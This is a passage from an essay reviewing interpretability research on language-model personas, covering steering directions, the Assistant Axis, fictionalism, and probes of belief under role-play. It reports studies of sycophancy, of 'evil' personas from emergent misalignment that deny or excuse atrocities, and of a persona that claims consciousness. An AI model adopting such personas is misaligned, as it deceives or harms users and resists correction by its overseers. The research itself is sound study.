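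The reply also leaves the forecaster's problem unsolved. A selective realist could steer the language model on thousands of questions, record which answers change, and use this table of measured effects in place of the word "malicious". A statistical model based on the table could then make forecasts for similar questions. But when a developer first lets the language model manage a bank account, the table may contain nothing similar, while a forecaster can still use "malicious" to predict what it might do. The trait word is therefore useful for forecasts that go well beyond existing measurements. That doesn't make it true, though, and part of its usefulness may come from something that "malicious" and "careless" have in common.

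### Characters learned from text

The persona selection model gives the human-like character a larger role than selective realism does. It also explains where the directions come from, because it holds that post-training reuses representations of character traits from pre-training. Marks and colleagues cite features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that respond to people who show these traits in ordinary text. Adding these features to a model's activations makes the assistant show the traits too.

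Their account also helps explain behaviour that nobody would predict from a list of desirable traits. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers had no reason to train it to say this. The claim is less surprising if the assistant draws on descriptions of human shopkeepers, though it is easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

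The evidence from activations may make the account look stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues point out that representations from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those created in post-training. In that case, researchers would mostly find reused representations even if post-training had also created many new ones.

Some behaviour doesn't fit any plausible character. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a novel in which a character claims that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. In their view, the language model is still portraying the assistant, but its own limitations cause errors. They count a mistake as evidence against their account only if the text serves some purpose other than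 portraying the character.

Blaming a failed prediction on bad portrayal is reasonable for arithmetic, where researchers can check whether the model makes the same mistake in other roles and formats. Without such a check, this explanation could excuse any failed prediction. Limited ability cannot explain the failed predictions about sycophancy, because the models that gave way to users in one conversation held firm in another, after rating independent judgement highly in a questionnaire. A defender would have to say instead that the questionnaire changed which character the model was portraying.

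Marks and colleagues leave open whether the language model has aims of its own behind the assistant's character. They also ask whether models will stay as persona-like when developers use much more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outcomes).

### Regions of persona space

Beckmann and Butlin connect characters more closely to the activations. They define a persona as a stable dispositional profile that researchers can identify again in other contexts and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Their case rests on three hypotheses:

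- Persona directions are "gateway features". A model's weights already contain many patterns of inference, some of which contradict each other, and the position along a persona direction determines which of them are active in almost any context.
- Persona directions together form a space, and a combination of positions specifies the model's overall profile.
- The space contains stable regions that correspond to coherent personas. A model tends to settle in such a region and resists leaving it.

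The third hypothesis matters most for realism about characters, because if personas blended into each other, any line around one would be arbitrary. Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three regions: the default assistant, the "evil" persona of emergent misalignment, and a persona that claims to be conscious. They call the last one Aura, a name the philosopher David Chalmers gave to the entities people write to him about after long conversations with chatbots.

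The evidence for boundaries is mixed. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice move in similar directions, but training on insecure code and on bad medical advice produced directions with little similarity. Beckmann and Butlin cite research in which a model that had become "evil" during a conversation was hard to bring back. But Lu and colleagues found that a model's position along the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. If a boundary kept a model in its region, the model's position should depend less on that message.

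Beckmann and Butlin also ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that leads the model towards Aura. In the first, they capped activations along the Assistant Axis only while the model was writing its replies. The cap kept those replies near the assistant end, but it barely changed the model's position on the axis while it processed the user's messages. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages, and that the persona is therefore not continuously active.

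The second experiment tested what carries the persona from one reply to the next. As a model processes each token, it stores numbers computed from the activations and uses them to process later tokens. Beckmann and Butlin let the model process an Aura conversation, then changed the stored numbers for its own earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, at layers 32 to 47, without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". On twelve further questions about subjects such as experience, AI morality and safety, a judge scored the answers from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The edit lowered the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

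Beckmann and Butlin call these results preliminary, and ten answers after one conversation are weaker evidence than answers after ten different conversations would be. But because the words in the transcript didn't change, the experiment suggests that the persona depends partly on a stored internal state and not just on the transcript. A selective realist can accept such a state without accepting a human-like character. The description of Aura was still useful because it was the reason to expect that answers about experience and safety would change together.

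### Directions that follow the active persona

A direction could replace a character more easily if it meant the same thing whichever persona was active. Gilg and colleagues tested this with 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. They put a compliant answer in Gemma's turn and took the reading along their preference direction. With no persona prompt, the average reading was 4.52 lower for the harmful requests than for the harmless ones. With a prompt that made the persona evil, the average was 1.15 higher for the harmful requests.

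The wording of the conversation might have caused this, so a second probe was trained on a text encoder, which turns text into numbers but doesn't play a character. The encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not change sign. Wording can therefore explain some of the change, but probably not the reversal.

The direction also carried some information about choices under other personas. Gemma's task scores under the evil persona correlated with its default scores at −0.146, while predictions from the default direction correlated with the evil persona's scores at +0.243. This improvement is modest, because reversing the default scores would already give +0.146, and a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance. Steering had a much larger effect. On average over six personas, the probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.05 with the strongest push away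 from it to about 0.95 with the strongest push towards it.

In open-ended conversations, pushing along the same direction appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian, but it did not make the default assistant more evil. The direction seems to represent something like "good by the standards of the active persona". A forecaster may need only the reading along this direction to predict which task the model will choose, but must also know which persona is active to predict how a push will change an open-ended conversation.

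Gilg and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. Steering did not have a comparable effect in the larger Qwen model. In Qwen, the default direction also predicted almost nothing about a persona created by fine-tuning the model to be sadistic. They claim that a preference direction exists but do not claim that it is the only one.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a similar dependence for truth. They computed a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q along this direction, the margin for a set of questions is the sum of

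φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)

A negative margin means the direction ranks the answers in the wrong order. A short exchange in which the user declares an "opposite day" made the margin negative. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the data they used to find the direction, so that the direction would track facts rather than just the expected reply.

The improved direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model's lines describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually include a claim to be a god. The margin for questions about chakras became negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy fell similarly, from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the readings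 switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much weaker effects.

Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to a role, and they doubt that the model's knowledge or beliefs change. They tested only a few conversations, and they measured activations after the answer, so they did not establish that the direction causes the answers. Even so, a researcher who validates a "factual" direction on short prompts can't assume that it will mean the same thing twenty messages later.

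A selective realist could respond by adding a second set of readings. Positions along some directions would identify the active persona, which would determine how to interpret positions along the others. This scheme would need no trait words in principle, and it resembles Beckmann and Butlin's first hypothesis. But it would have to make good predictions for personas not used to build it, and the weak transfer to the evil persona and the sadist suggests this would be difficult.

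### Patterns with exceptions

On Dennett's view, the need to know which persona is active might be enough to make personas real. As Keeling and Street explain his criterion, a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than the "bit map", which lists everything.

A simplified example shows how failed predictions affect this. Suppose a model answers 1,000 requests, half of them harmfully. Recording each answer as harmful or harmless takes 1,000 bits. If a persona description predicts a proportion p of the answers correctly, we can record the description plus its exceptions, and an efficient code for the exceptions takes about

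1,000 × (−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)) bits

This takes 469 bits at 90% accuracy, 881 at 70% and 934 at 65%. If describing the pattern takes another 100 bits, the totals are 569, 981 and 1,034. So the pattern is still worth having at 70% accuracy, despite many failed predictions, but not at 65%.

With 10,000 answers, however, the description with 65% accuracy needs about 9,440 bits and beats the bit map again. Given enough data, almost any description that does better than chance will beat the bit map, so comparison with rival descriptions is a harder test. An account of the underlying computation is far too long to compete, but a reading along a direction is only one number. If readings and a simple rule predicted the answers as well as the character does, Dennett's criterion would favour the readings, at least for someone who could take them. The comparison of forecasts from training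 data, position and description would measure whether they predict as well.

Keeling and Street have a good answer to one kind of failure. They locate characters in the conversation, so a model that holds firm in one conversation and gives way in another may have taken part in two characters. But then neither character supports a forecast about a third conversation, which is usually what a forecaster wants.

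Adding personas to the description can recover some of the lost accuracy. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a proposal by Goldstein and Lederman that the model in a conversation desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has any goals the prompt specifies. Aura doesn't fit this proposal because it can appear without any instruction. Beckmann and Butlin recommend adding such personas to the account, and they think it would still be manageable if there are only a few stable regions. If researchers had to add a persona for every failed prediction, the description would soon be as long as the list of answers.

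### The model and its characters

*Fictionalism about Personas*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three ways to understand a model that takes on a persona. Realists think the model itself has the persona's mental states, simulationists think the model simulates the persona, and fictionalists think the persona is a fictional character the model generates. The paper argues that realists cannot explain how training would produce the mental states, and that simulationism raises difficult conceptual questions if we take it literally. It recommends that researchers who study a model's internals distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters.

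Fictionalism can explain why persona descriptions work as well as they do. Readers can predict what a malicious character will do because a competent novelist keeps the character malicious, even if the novelist is kind. Fictionalism can also explain some of the failures. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another, and there is no further fact about which is correct. There may likewise be no fact about whether an assistant is sycophantic if it holds firm in one conversation and gives way in the next.

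The position overlaps with its rivals. Marks and colleagues also treat the assistant as something like a character in a story, and attribute beliefs and goals to that character, not to the language model. A fictionalist can accept persona directions too, by treating them as the equivalent of an author's notes. The direction for malice would then represent that the current character is malicious. The direction would be a real property of the model, but it would not make the model malicious.

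If a persona is only a character, playing it should leave the model's own representation of the facts mostly unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with ten historical figures and five typical people of their periods. For each person, it collected false statements the person would have believed and false statements on the same topics they would have rejected. Charles Darwin's list of beliefs includes the claim that a luminiferous ether transmits light waves.

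They trained probes to separate true from false statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1:

(s − s_F) / (s_T − s_F)

where s is a statement's score, s_F the average for false statements and s_T the average for true ones. If s_F is −2 and s_T is 3, a statement that rises from −1.5 to −0.5 has moved 0.2 of the way from false to true. Sturgeon and colleagues call such a movement the lift.

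They also ran two behavioural tests. In the first, they put a false claim in the model's turn, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether the model defended the claim. In the second, they checked whether the model used the claim to answer a further question. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Open character training is more thorough than ordinary fine-tuning on in-character answers. It first trains the model to favour answers that follow a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

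| Training | Lift | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a historical character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced convincing characters, who passed 98% of the identity checks, but the model usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. Prompts also changed the model's answers without much changing its representation of truth. Fictionalists should expect roughly these results. Emergent misalignment fits their view less well, because the model's representation of truth changed along with its answers.

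The comparison isn't entirely even, because the false statements differed between the historical characters and the misaligned models, and the lift of +0.28 comes from statements that deny atrocities or endorse the people responsible, the group with the largest shift. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may track how plausible or coherent a statement is, not whether the model believes it. They cite the rotation of the truth direction as further evidence of a changed outlook, since the directions before and after emergent misalignment had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. But rotation alone is a poor measure of how far a model's outlook has changed, because open character training rotated the direction further, to an average cosine similarity of 0.40, with a smaller lift.

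These results also seem to conflict with those of Lampinen and colleagues, whose readings reversed after a few turns of role-play. Those reversals occurred on questions about the conversation's subject, such as chakras or the model's consciousness, after a long dialogue in which the model had apparently made the claims itself. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly used prompts or training to set up a character, then tested individual statements about the world. Either difference could explain the conflict, and so could the different probes.

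Beckmann and Butlin use Sturgeon and colleagues' findings to distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas. They mention research in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, while a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona did not. On this account, when an assistant plays Darwin, Darwin is only a role, and the assistant persona remains active underneath. Many failed predictions from prompted trait profiles might then concern roles rather than deeper personas. But a realist who uses this defence needs to measure a persona's depth before the prediction fails.

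### Behaviour before activations

Friedman and Duede think that researchers who match activations with psychological words are working in the wrong order. These researchers usually list the features of a mental state such as belief, look for an internal representation that has them, and conclude that the model has the state. Friedman and Duede consider this method too fragile. One classifier appeared to detect truth until other researchers tested it on negated sentences, where it failed. "True" may also apply to nearly the same training examples as "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts", and researchers cannot tell from a probe trained on those examples which label is right.

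Friedman and Duede are particularly concerned about states that resemble belief. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can guide what she does and says as consistently as belief would, but it changes with the practical situation, while belief is more stable and responds to evidence. To tell which she has, we have to observe her in several situations where the two lead to different behaviour. Friedman and Duede want researchers to test language models in the same way, with severe tests that cover many realistic contexts and include internal measurements.

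Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment goes some way towards this. A single question would have shown only that both Darwin and the misaligned model assert false things, but the challenge and the reasoning task distinguished them. The activations also helped, because within a historical character, the probe's score for a statement predicted whether the model would defend it. The correlation was only 0.21, but the model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. A severe test in Friedman and Duede's sense would also vary the practical stakes, to check whether the misaligned model believes its claims or merely accepts them.

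Researchers who test behaviour first still need human-like vocabulary to decide which situations to test, but the results can help them choose between words. Sturgeon and colleagues' misaligned models had learned to give bad medical advice, as either a malicious or a careless person might. A careless character should get ordinary facts wrong as readily as it misjudges atrocities. But the lift was largest for statements that deny or excuse atrocities and close to zero for neutral facts, and the Llama model defended harmful falsehoods 56% of the time and ordinary truths 35% of the time. This favours "malicious" over "careless", although "extremist" would fit the results at least as well. A forecaster who knew only that training had moved the model along a direction would not have known to test statements about atrocities.
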